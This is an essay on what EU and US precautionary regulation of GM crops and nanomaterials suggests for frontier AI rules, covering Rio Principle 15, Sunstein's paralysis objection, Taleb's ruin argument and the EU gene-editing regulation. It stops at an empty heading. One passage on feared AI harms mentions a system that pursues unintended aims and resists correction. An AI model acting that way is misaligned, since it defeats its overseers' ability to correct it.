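# What precautionary regulation of GM crops and nanomaterials teaches frontier AI policy

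## Background: precaution and the three technologies

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow governments, and in stricter versions require them, to act against a possible harm before science has established it. Governments have used it mostly for the environment, health and food. Two of its longest-running applications are to genetically modified (GM) crops and engineered nanomaterials, which the European Union began to regulate while researchers still disagreed about the dangers. Lawmakers are now in a similar position with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several of the rules they have written for it reuse features of the earlier regulations, such as a threshold that determines which products are covered and a requirement that developers produce evidence.

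### From household management to treaty law

Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds the idea that prevention is better than cure in a thirteenth-century book of Jewish aphorisms. The legal principle is much younger and comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which legislators had written into clean-air law by the 1970s. English writers usually translate *Vorsorge* as foresight or precaution, but Sonja Boehmer Christiansen, in a chapter of *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), argues that the word means more than this. She traces it to a tradition of good household management, in which state, economy and individual steer change together, so the German idea was as much about planning as about forbidding. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 had a similar rule. According to the OECD's *The precautionary principle*, authorities could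 require protective measures or ban an activity if the risk was not too remote, without having to show that the activity would do damage.

The principle then spread through environmental agreements. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, traces it through two conferences on North Sea pollution. In 1987 ministers agreed that they might have to limit the most dangerous substances before they had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they went further and promised to act on persistent, toxic substances even where no evidence proved the link.

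In June 1992, governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures. Stirling notes in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that more states have accepted this version of the principle than any other, and that they include the United States, where the principle has been poorly received. Principle 15 covers only serious or irreversible damage and cost-effective measures, and other formulations go much further.

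The Maastricht Treaty carried the principle into European law in the same year. The consolidated treaty text now in force (European Union, 2012) makes precaution a basis of environmental policy without defining it. The next paragraph of the same article obliges lawmakers to consider the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, which critics of European precaution tend to forget. The article covers only the environment, but the European Commission argued in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) for applying the principle to human, animal and plant health as well. Two years later, in a case about medicines that Bourguignon cites, a European court called precaution a general principle of Community law, under which protection takes precedence over economic interests.

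The precautionary principle has weaker legal standing outside Europe. The European Commission holds that it has also become a general principle of international law, while some legal scholars regard it as a non-binding political guideline and point to its poor record in trade law. However, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments concluded in January 2000, gives it legal force for GM organisms. Under the protocol, an exporter must obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of living modified organisms meant for release into the environment.

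### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is the likelihood and size of that harm, and it depends on exposure. A protein that kills caterpillars is a hazard to butterflies, but the risk to a given butterfly species depends on how much of the protein reaches the plants its caterpillars eat.

Regulators face uncertainty, in Bourguignon's sense, when they can name the likely harm but not its probability, and ignorance when they cannot name the harm either. When they know both the harm and its probability, the principle of prevention applies instead of precaution. The economists Gollier and Treich, whom the OECD cites, draw a distinction useful for new technologies between prevention, which manages a risk, and precaution, which manages the wait for better information.

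In practice the line is blurry, because science always leaves some doubt. Stirling goes further, arguing that reducing every kind of ignorance to a single probability is unscientific and benefits incumbent interests most. The objection has merit, but a regulator who declines to estimate a probability still has to decide, and the decision will imply a probability.

### GM crops

A GM crop is a plant into whose DNA developers have inserted new genes, sometimes from an unrelated species. Researchers made the first GM plant, an antibiotic-resistant tobacco, in 1983, according to *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*. Nearly everything farmers have planted since carries one or both of two traits, which the WHO's *Food, genetically modified* (2014) explains:

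- Insect resistance. The plant carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and makes the bacterium's insecticidal toxin in its own tissue. Farmers already used the same toxin as a conventional insecticide.
- Herbicide tolerance. A bacterial gene lets the crop survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so the farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

American farmers quickly adopted herbicide-tolerant and Bt seed after companies began selling it for major crops in 1996. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* reports that herbicide-tolerant seed covered 96 percent of the country's soybean area in 2025 and Bt seed 87 percent of its maize area. The worldwide area of GM crops reached a record 216 million hectares that year, according to figures from the market analyst AgbioInvestor in AgriBusiness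 Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. This success is narrow, since soybeans and maize alone made up more than four fifths of the global total in 2024, and cotton and canola most of the rest, according to Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025).

Europe is the main exception. EU farmers grow only one GM crop, the insect-resistant maize MON810, and only in Spain and Portugal (Quemada, 2022, *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*). Yet the EU had approved 107 GM foods for use, according to Caradus (2023, *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*), and its livestock farmers import GM feed. EU regulation has therefore restricted the growing of GM crops far more than their use in food and feed.

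Around 2000, the main fears about GM food were that an inserted gene might introduce an allergen, or that the antibiotic-resistance genes developers used as markers might pass to bacteria in the human gut. The environmental concerns the WHO lists are the escape of engineered genes into wild relatives, harm to insects that are not pests, loss of plant diversity and heavier use of chemicals. People also worried that a few chemical companies would end up controlling the seed market.

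Timing made this worse. The first GM foods sold to European shoppers were neither cheaper nor tastier, so even a small risk seemed not worth taking. They also arrived during food scares unrelated to genetics, above all Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease (BSE). *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes how BSE destroyed trust in food safety bodies, how Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM food in supermarkets, and how Marks & Spencer dropped GM ingredients in March 1999, soon followed by Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco.

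### Engineered nanomaterials

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with a structure between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in at least one dimension. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, adds the condition, shared by many definitions, that the small structure must produce properties that the material lacks in bulk form.

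Much of the difference comes from geometry. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/*d*, so a gram of 30-nanometre particles has ten times the surface area of a gram of 300-nanometre particles of the same substance. Surface area matters because it is where a particle touches living tissue. At the smallest sizes, quantum effects can also change how a material behaves. These effects are a problem for chemicals regulation, which usually measures exposure by mass.

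Animal experiments partly supported the idea. In 1990 two teams found that titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide particles of 20 to 30 nanometres inflamed rats' lungs far more than particles of 250 or 500 nanometres, and follow-up work in 1992 found that surface area predicted the damage better than mass. Other researchers, in 2006 and 2007, found no such correlation. Hansen and colleagues report both sets of results. Surface area probably matters for some particles, alongside shape, crystal structure and coating.

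Around 2000, fears about nanomaterials rested largely on analogy. Epidemiologists had linked the ultrafine particles in diesel exhaust to heart and lung disease, and engineered particles are the same size. Carbon nanotubes, which are long, thin cylinders of carbon, look like asbestos fibres under a microscope. Evidence for the asbestos comparison came in 2008, when Poland and colleagues placed nanotubes in the body cavity of mice and found that long ones caused asbestos-like inflammation while short ones did not. This method bypassed the airways' defences, so the experiment alone could not show how breathing nanotubes would affect workers, but later inhalation studies by manufacturers also found inflamed lungs. Silver nanoparticles, which kill bacteria, raised concern because companies were putting them in many household goods, and without labelling rules no one knew how much was being used.

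Shoppers hardly noticed the spread of nanomaterials. One public inventory of consumer products that reportedly contained them grew from 212 entries in March 2006 to 1,317 in March 2011, but there was no backlash comparable to the one against GM food in supermarkets.

### Two approaches to regulation

The EU wrote new laws specifically for GM crops. By default, a seed company may not sell a GM crop there until the authorities have assessed and approved it. The United States has no statute specific to GM crops, and its agencies instead apply the laws they already had for food, pesticides and plant pests. Caradus, who works for a plant-technology company and favours lighter rules, dates that choice to 1984.

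- 1984 to 1986: American agencies conclude that existing statutes will do. The Food and Drug Administration decides to treat genetically engineered products no differently from conventional ones, and the White House confirms the overall division of labour in 1986.
- 1990: The European Community adopts its first directive on releasing GM organisms, which requires consent beforehand.
- 1994 to 1996: The Food and Drug Administration clears a slow-ripening GM tomato, and GM soybeans, maize and cotton go on sale in the United States.
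- 1999 to 2003: EU approvals come to a halt as governments stop deciding. Meanwhile the EU rebuilds its system with Directive 2001/18 on deliberate release and Regulation 1829/2003 on GM food and feed.
- 2011: The European Commission recommends a definition of "nanomaterial", which it updates in 2022.
- 2020: Specific data requirements for nanomaterials start to apply under REACH, the EU's general chemicals law.
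- 2026: The EU adopts a separate law for gene-edited plants.

Nanomaterials fit the contrast less neatly. The EU added clauses on them to its laws on chemicals, cosmetics, novel foods and biocides instead of passing a single nanomaterials act. The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2024) notes that, as a result, a substance can count as a nanomaterial under one law but not another. Some clauses, such as those for cosmetics, require a safety assessment by an EU scientific committee, while others require only more data. American regulators again used an existing statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, to cover the new materials.

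### Frontier AI in December 2026

A frontier model is a very large neural network that a company trains on text, computer code, images and other data. Training sets billions of numerical parameters, and not even the developer can tell from them everything the model will be able to do. Developers find out through testing, and sometimes after release. By December 2026, the leading models, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that make plans, write and run code, use other software, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

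The feared harms fall into three groups. People might misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues aims they did not intend and resists correction. Systemic accidents might also occur, in which banks, hospitals or power grids that depend on the same few models fail together. In the terms defined above, misuse mostly involves uncertainty, because experts can describe the harm but disagree about the odds. Loss of control is closer to ignorance, because the system that would cause it may not exist yet.

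The main rules in force are these:

- The EU's AI Act has since August 2025 obliged providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.
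- China's interim measures of 2023 require providers of generative AI services that can sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.
- The US federal government relies on existing law and on voluntary commitments by the companies.

Only the Chinese measures come close to requiring prior approval. As written, Western AI law in 2026 is therefore much less precautionary than European GM law was in 1990.

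### Two errors and four results

A regulator facing an unproven danger can go wrong in two ways. Restricting a product that is in fact safe is a false alarm, and allowing one that is in fact harmful is a missed harm. Suppose *p* is the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the loss if people use it and it is, and *B* the benefit they forgo if the regulator blocks it and it is safe. Blocking it has the lower expected cost when

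*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the possible harm is nine times the possible benefit, a 10 percent chance of harm is the break-even point. Much of the dispute over precaution is about what to do when no one knows whether *p* is 1 percent or 30 percent. In the formula, the choice is also final, but a regulator can often wait, run tests and decide again.

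Missed harms are well documented. Refiners put lead in petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s despite early warnings, and Bourguignon lists mercury, DDT and passive smoking among similar cases. False alarms are harder to document because a product that never reached the market leaves few records. A warning that once seemed like a false alarm can also look more reasonable later. The OECD gives the example of early nineteenth-century opponents of steam railways, who predicted disaster for health and safety. Their specific predictions were wrong, but it is less clear now that they had nothing to worry about, since outdoor air pollution killed an estimated 4.2 million people in 2016 and the climate is warming.

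GM and nanomaterial regulation is therefore better judged by four results than by a count of errors alone. Harm prevented comes first because it is the purpose of regulation, but it is hard to measure, since nobody observes the harm that would have happened without the rule. Cost includes what firms spend on compliance and the lost benefit of products that came late or never. Capture occurs when an organised group bends a rule in its favour. This is most often the regulated firms, though campaigners and rival producers can do it too. Trade conflict arises when one country bars what another already sells. It has been a serious problem for GM crops because soybeans and maize cross borders in bulk, and a single cargo can mix the harvests of many farms.

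## What a precautionary rule says: harm, evidence and remedy

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. EU law on GM crops goes much further and keeps a product off the market until the authorities approve it. People call both rules precautionary, and some of the dispute over the precautionary principle arises because critics attack one kind of rule while supporters defend the other.

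Philosophers have made such rules easier to compare by breaking them into parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* credits Sandin (1999) and Manson (2002) with showing that versions of the principle typically combine a harm, a degree of uncertainty and an action. Randall (2011), whose work the encyclopedia also covers, writes the result as a conditional: if evidence stronger than E points to a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. With the burden of proof added, a rule has four slots to fill:

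- Harm: how bad the possible damage must be before the rule applies.
- Evidence: how much reason there must be to expect that damage.
- Remedy: what the authorities then do.
- Burden of proof: who has to produce the evidence, and who loses if it is missing.

A regulator who uses the break-even formula *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*) must estimate *p*, the probability that the product is harmful. The evidence slot replaces that estimate with a standard, such as a credible scientific hypothesis. This helps when nobody can estimate *p*, but a vague standard leaves the decision to whoever interprets it.

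### Three texts compared

| | Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) | Commission Communication (2000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Effects that may breach the EU's chosen level of protection |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links may be unproven | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
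| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, not specified | Anything from research funding to a ban, under conditions |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity | On the producer where a product needs prior approval, otherwise case by case |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading of Principle 15 as only a rule about arguments, under which a government may not defend inaction solely by citing a lack of certainty. Principle 15 does not specify how far short of certainty the evidence may fall, so a government can comply with it while doing very little.

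The Wingspread statement came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe. They dropped the words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective", and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The full text, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), also calls for an open and democratic process and for considering every alternative, including no action. It does not set the standard of proof. Few new products would pass if proponents had to show near-certain safety, but if they only had to complete a set of tests, the rule would resemble the way many countries already regulate medicines and pesticides.

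The European Commission filled in the slots in far more detail. Before officials invoke the principle, they must identify a possible adverse effect, evaluate the available science, and find that it cannot settle the size of the risk. A minority view among scientists counts if the minority is credible. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and doing nothing is a legitimate answer. If they do act, the Commission sets these conditions:

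- Proportionality. The measure should fit the chosen level of protection and should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider milder options such as reduced exposure or tighter controls, although a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response.
- Non-discrimination. Officials should treat comparable situations alike, and may not use a product's origin or production process as an arbitrary reason for treating it differently.
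- Consistency. The measure should resemble those already taken in similar areas where the data are complete.
- Examination of benefits and costs. Officials compare acting with not acting, over the short and long term, with an economic analysis where one is feasible. Public acceptability also counts, and health weighs more than money.
- Provisional measures. A restriction lasts while the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept. The Commission ties this to the progress of science and sets no time limit.
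- Review. Research has to continue, and officials must re-examine the measure as results come in.

These conditions meet most of the usual complaints about precaution on paper, but they leave officials a lot of discretion in practice. Politicians choose the level of protection, and if they set it high enough, almost any measure can be proportionate. A provisional restriction with no deadline can last for decades if nobody does the research that would end it. The Commission offered the conditions as general guidance, and it noted that where EU institutions have broad discretion, judges look only for manifest error, misuse of power or a clear breach of the limits of that discretion.

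### The paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers Principle 15 sensible, but he objects to a strong rule under which governments must regulate anything that might harm people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argues that such a rule gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

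GM food is one of his examples. Suppose a government must allow or ban a new crop and does not yet know whether it is safe:

| | The crop is safe and useful | The crop is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow it | Cheaper and healthier food | Worst case: lasting ecological damage and widespread illness |
| Ban it | Worst case: many deaths that better food would have prevented | The damage never happens |

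The strong rule rules out the first row, because allowing the crop might cause grave harm and nobody has shown that it will not. It also rules out the second row, because a ban might cause many deaths and nobody can show that it will not. Those are the only two rows, so the rule leaves the government no option.

Besides forgoing benefits, a precaution can do harm by pushing people towards a substitute with risks of its own, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Regulation also costs money, and that expense can itself cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of the regulatory spending that leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, though Sunstein treats the link as disputed. By his figures, a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved anywhere from six to more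 than a hundred lives. At $7 million per death, the expense might have caused nearly 30 deaths.

The Wingspread statement's wording makes it hard to defend the reply that the statement applies to activities and that a ban is not an activity. Just before the famous passage, SEHN's text lists government entities among those who must take a precautionary approach "to all human endeavors". The instruction to examine alternatives does at least make officials look at both rows of the table, but it gives no rule for choosing.

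Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why people find the strong rule helpful even though it is so empty. Losses from something new feel worse than gains that never arrive, and vivid dangers draw attention away from dull ones, so people usually see only one danger. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because people can also have good reasons to focus on one danger, such as when it is greater or better supported by evidence.

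The replies to Sunstein build on this, and one is to require a minimum of plausibility. Resnik, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks for reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments, such as an analogy with a known case, support the hypothesis. This requirement excludes dangers that somebody merely imagined. But Sunstein already grants a low threshold of this kind, so the reply works only if the threshold is high enough to exclude one of the two worst cases.

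Steel (2014) adds a requirement that the remedy pass its own test. If a rule recommends a precaution, the same rule must not also recommend against it. Suppose a rule calls for action wherever scientists can describe a plausible way for thousands of people to die. A worldwide ban on a vitamin-enriched crop then fails if nutritionists can describe how the ban would leave thousands to die of deficiency. The rule-maker has two ways out:

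- Demand stronger evidence, until only one of the two dangers still qualifies. Steel would raise the standard no further than consistency needs, because otherwise uncertainty becomes an excuse for inaction again.
- Choose a different remedy. Planting the crop only where it has no wild relatives, for instance, might avoid both dangers. If several remedies pass, Steel picks the cheapest.

Together these replies seem to answer the charge of literal paralysis. But they require someone to judge how plausible each danger is, and the strong rule was appealing because it seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

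### Maximin and catastrophes

Maximin, a rule from decision theory, is another way to choose between the rows. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires a ranking of the outcomes but no probabilities. It does not always lead to prohibition. In the crop example, under maximin, a government that considers lasting ecological damage worse than the deaths from a ban should ban the crop, and one with the opposite ranking should allow it.

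Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and the other either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, 6 rather than 5. If the better outcome has a probability of 99 percent in each case, the first option yields 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

Nor is maximin the only rule that can pass for precaution. Hansson (1997) imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save, at the cost of some harm to the animals that drink from it. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

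| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best one in the same column and selects the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favours adding iron. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Two people who both want to be careful can therefore disagree about adding iron to the lake even when they agree on every number.

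The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when maximin is reasonable. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added a fourth:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could end in unacceptable outcomes.
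4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

He illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. The first either pays 100 dollars or gets you shot, and the second either pays 50 dollars or gets you a slap on the wrist. You have no idea of the odds in either. Most people would take the second, because an extra 50 dollars is not worth the danger of being shot.

Gardiner thought that GM crops could meet these conditions. The second is doubtful, because a well-fed shopper with plenty of other food may satisfy it but a family short of food would not. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, makes a similar point about people in extreme deprivation, and says that GM crops now look "badly out of date" as an example. He also objects that the second condition makes the rule close to trivial. Hardly anyone needs a principle to recommend avoiding a catastrophe when it means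 giving up almost nothing, and the real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, makes a more radical criticism. It denies that one principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, offers several practices from navigation instead, and rejects ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong. The objection to ranking has some force, because a rule can require very severe harm but very little evidence before it applies, and calling the whole rule weak or strong hides this.

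Sunstein's position is between Gardiner's and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Maximin*, he concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he allows for a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments may take elaborate steps against horrific risks whose probability they cannot estimate. He would have them decide how far to go by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating it. Suppose a technology might bring 2 billion dollars a year in net benefits or lose 10 million. Under maximin, a regulator would ban it. But a loss of 10 million is tolerable and the possible gain is enormous, so the regulator can reject the ban without knowing any probabilities. The answer is less clear when the possible gains and losses are both huge. Sunstein puts AI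 in this class because a rule that eliminated its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains.

All of this assumes that regulators should attend to worst cases because the odds are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a different reason, that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. A regulator who accepts this can justify caution without claiming ignorance, and can give the worst case extra weight while still counting the other outcomes.

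### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that GM crops pose a catastrophic risk. Nassim Taleb is a risk theorist best known for his writing on "black swans", rare events with extreme consequences. The paper reserves the precautionary principle for risks of ruin, meaning a loss from which an entire system cannot recover. It uses this limit to answer the objection that precaution leads to paralysis. Crossing a road is risky, but one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else, so ordinary risk management is enough.

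Their case against GM crops has four steps:

1. Small risks of ruin add up. If each exposure carries an independent chance *q* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* at one in 10,000, this comes to 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and over 99 percent after 50,000.
2. Ruin has no finite price. The loss lasts forever, so they count it as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. In the break-even formula, *B* / (*B* + *H*) falls to zero as *H* grows, and any *p* above zero is enough to justify a ban.
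3. Analysts can find out whether a harm could spread through a whole system by studying how its parts connect. They do not need to know the probability.
4. GM crops can spread in this way. They cross with wild plants, after which nobody can take the new genes back, and ingredients made from them are in much of the processed food that people eat. In traditional breeding, harmful variants died out locally over generations. Engineered crops skip that filter and go straight into large, uniform plantings.

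Taleb and his co-authors therefore want severe limits on GM crops and would require proponents to show near-certain safety. They exempt nuclear power in small amounts because they expect its accidents to stay local.

The first step depends on *q* staying roughly constant. If people learn enough from each exposure to halve the next risk, the total risk from a series that starts at one in 10,000 never exceeds two in 10,000. The second step has problems too. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the physician Steven Novella largely accepts that society should not gamble with its own extinction, but he would still run a fusion experiment that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth and could otherwise provide cheap, clean power. Infinite losses also bring the paralysis back. If a ban had any chance of contributing to the collapse of civilisation, say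 through famine and war, both rows of the table would carry an infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the appeal to famine, which they compare to urging the poor to play Russian roulette, and blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy. They may be right about hunger, but this is a judgement about which dangers are plausible, and infinite losses were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

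Critics mostly attack the fourth step. The Parrott Lab, a crop genetics group at the University of Georgia, argues that no known mechanism would move genes between plants on the scale the argument needs. No plant species grows everywhere, adapting a crop to a new region takes many more genes than anyone has seen move, and crop diseases are mostly regional. The group reads the ruin scenario as a single disease wiping out a single global crop, whereas Taleb and his co-authors also worry about slow effects on health. Still, its objections about ecological spread are hard to answer. Novella adds that even invasive species, which he thinks are far riskier than GM crops, damage ecosystems without ending them. He also thinks each new GM crop is only a small shock, and he cites the paper's own claim that fragile systems recover from small shocks and break only under large ones, so that a hundred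 small shocks do not add up to a large one.

Taleb's standard response is the "carpenter fallacy". Carpenters build roulette wheels, but nobody asks them about the odds, and he argues that a biologist's knowledge of genes likewise does not help with estimating the probability of ruin. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, quoted the line with approval in 2015 but added that he was not calling Taleb's biologist critic wrong. The analogy defends only the first two steps. Just as a carpenter can check whether a wheel is tilted, a biologist can help judge whether a harm can spread from field to field, which depends on pollen, seeds and soils.

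Giovanni Tagliabue, a philosopher of the life sciences, argues in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) that even if the theory of ruin is sound, "GMO" does not pick out a class of plants with a shared level of risk. He compares Amflora, a potato engineered to lack one type of starch, with another potato that lacks the same starch because breeders induced random mutations. Taleb's argument condemns Amflora but applies much less to the other potato. Similarly, Roundup Ready maize is engineered to survive one herbicide, while Clearfield maize survives another because of induced mutations. Conventional breeding has also produced dangerous plants, including a celery that gave people rashes when they handled it and the highly toxic Lenape potato.

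## What sets the rule off: breeding method, particle size and training compute

Lawmakers have to decide which products a precautionary rule covers before anyone has assessed how dangerous those products are, because assessing everything would cost too much. They therefore choose a trigger, a feature that officials can check early and cheaply and that tends to accompany the danger. In the EU, the trigger for GM crops is the breeding method. For nanomaterials it is particle size, and for frontier AI it is mainly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

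Any proxy of this kind flags harmless products that have the feature and misses harmful ones that lack it. A trigger can also become less accurate over time as developers find new ways to make products.

### Breeding method

A process-based trigger depends on how a product is made, and a product-based trigger depends on what the product is or does. Canada has a product-based trigger for crops, so its authorities assess any plant with a novel trait, even if the breeder used only conventional methods. The EU has a process-based trigger under Directive 2001/18, which defines an organism as genetically modified if its genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination.

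Read literally, this definition covers thousands of older crop varieties. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and kept the few useful plants. Lawmakers did not want to require assessments for all of these, so an annex to the directive exempts mutagenesis. The preamble ties the exemption to techniques with a long record of safe use. Clearfield maize therefore needed no approval as a GM crop, while Roundup Ready maize did, although both survive a herbicide.

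The annex names mutagenesis without listing the techniques. By 2012 researchers had CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered the mutations it causes. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups brought a case over newer herbicide-tolerant varieties, and a French court referred the question to the Court of Justice. In January 2018 the court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, concluded that the exemption covered new techniques as well as old ones. The judges disagreed on 25 July 2018, in case C-528/16. They held that every organism produced by mutagenesis is a GMO and that only techniques with a long safety record are exempt. The newer ones might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes, and the judges thought a wider exemption would defeat the directive's precautionary purpose.

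After the ruling, a breeder who produced a mutation by irradiating seeds could sell the plant like any other new variety, while one who produced exactly the same mutation with CRISPR needed a full GM authorisation. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that this is hard to explain except as a bias against new techniques, since irradiation is no safer. The judges' position is easier to defend as a reading of the directive than as a judgement about risk. A long safety record is real evidence, and gene editing had little of one in 2018, but such a record is evidence mainly about the mutation a plant ends up with rather than the tool that made it.

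The trigger was also nearly impossible to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from an unrelated species, but no test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA. In that case, the authorities have to rely on what the breeder tells them.

Developers can also avoid a trigger by choosing a different method. The US Department of Agriculture long based its authority over GM plants largely on the use of DNA from plant pests. In 2011 it decided it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, because Scotts, the developer, had inserted the new genes with a gene gun and had used no pest DNA. Inserting the genes with the usual bacterium would have made the grass just as herbicide-tolerant.

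### The EU's new law on gene-edited plants

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026/1388) changes what triggers the rules for some of these plants. New genomic techniques (NGTs) are methods such as CRISPR that edit a plant's genome at a chosen place. The regulation also covers cisgenesis, the insertion of genes from the same species or from one that breeders can cross with it. Plants with genes from any other species stay under the old law. So do edited animals and microorganisms, because lawmakers thought too little was known about them. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) list the exclusion of animals and microorganisms among the reform's remaining limitations.

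A plant belongs to category 1 if conventional breeding or nature could also have produced it. The regulation turns this into numbers:

- Each targeted change may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (DNA letters), or delete any number.
- A protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes.
- Longer insertions must come from the breeders' gene pool. They may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
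- The plant may have at most 20 changes per single set of chromosomes, which works out at 40 for a tomato, with two sets, and 120 for bread wheat, with six.

Every other NGT plant belongs to category 2. The difference matters a great deal to a breeder:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before release or sale | Authorities verify that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation under GM law, with adapted data requirements |
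| Labelling | Seed and other planting material only | Products too, as GMOs |
| National bans on growing | Not available under GM law | Available |
| Organic farming | Prohibited for now, with unavoidable traces tolerated | Prohibited |

A plant cannot qualify for category 1, however small the edit, if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance. The lawmakers reason that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and that insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. These reasons concern the product, and the lawmakers acknowledge in the preamble that the weed problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop needs no GM authorisation. Caution makes sense for a trait with a known record, but the exclusion applies it only to breeders who use the new methods.

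The numerical criteria are also a proxy for risk. In an opinion on the website of a German organic farming federation, the law firm GGSC (2026) objects that the classification rests only on the kind and number of DNA changes, and that nobody has to show that a plant poses no risk. The objection overlooks the two excluded traits but is otherwise right. Deleting a single gene could in principle raise the level of a natural toxin and still leave the plant in category 1, while a harmless insertion of 21 nucleotides from outside the gene pool would put it in category 2. General food law offers some protection against the toxin, because a food whose composition has changed significantly counts as a novel food and needs its own risk assessment.

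The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to the *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, and applies from 17 July 2028. The European Commission must adopt the detailed implementing rules by then. Until that date, edited plants remain under the regime that the 2018 ruling confirmed.

### The lawsuits against the new law

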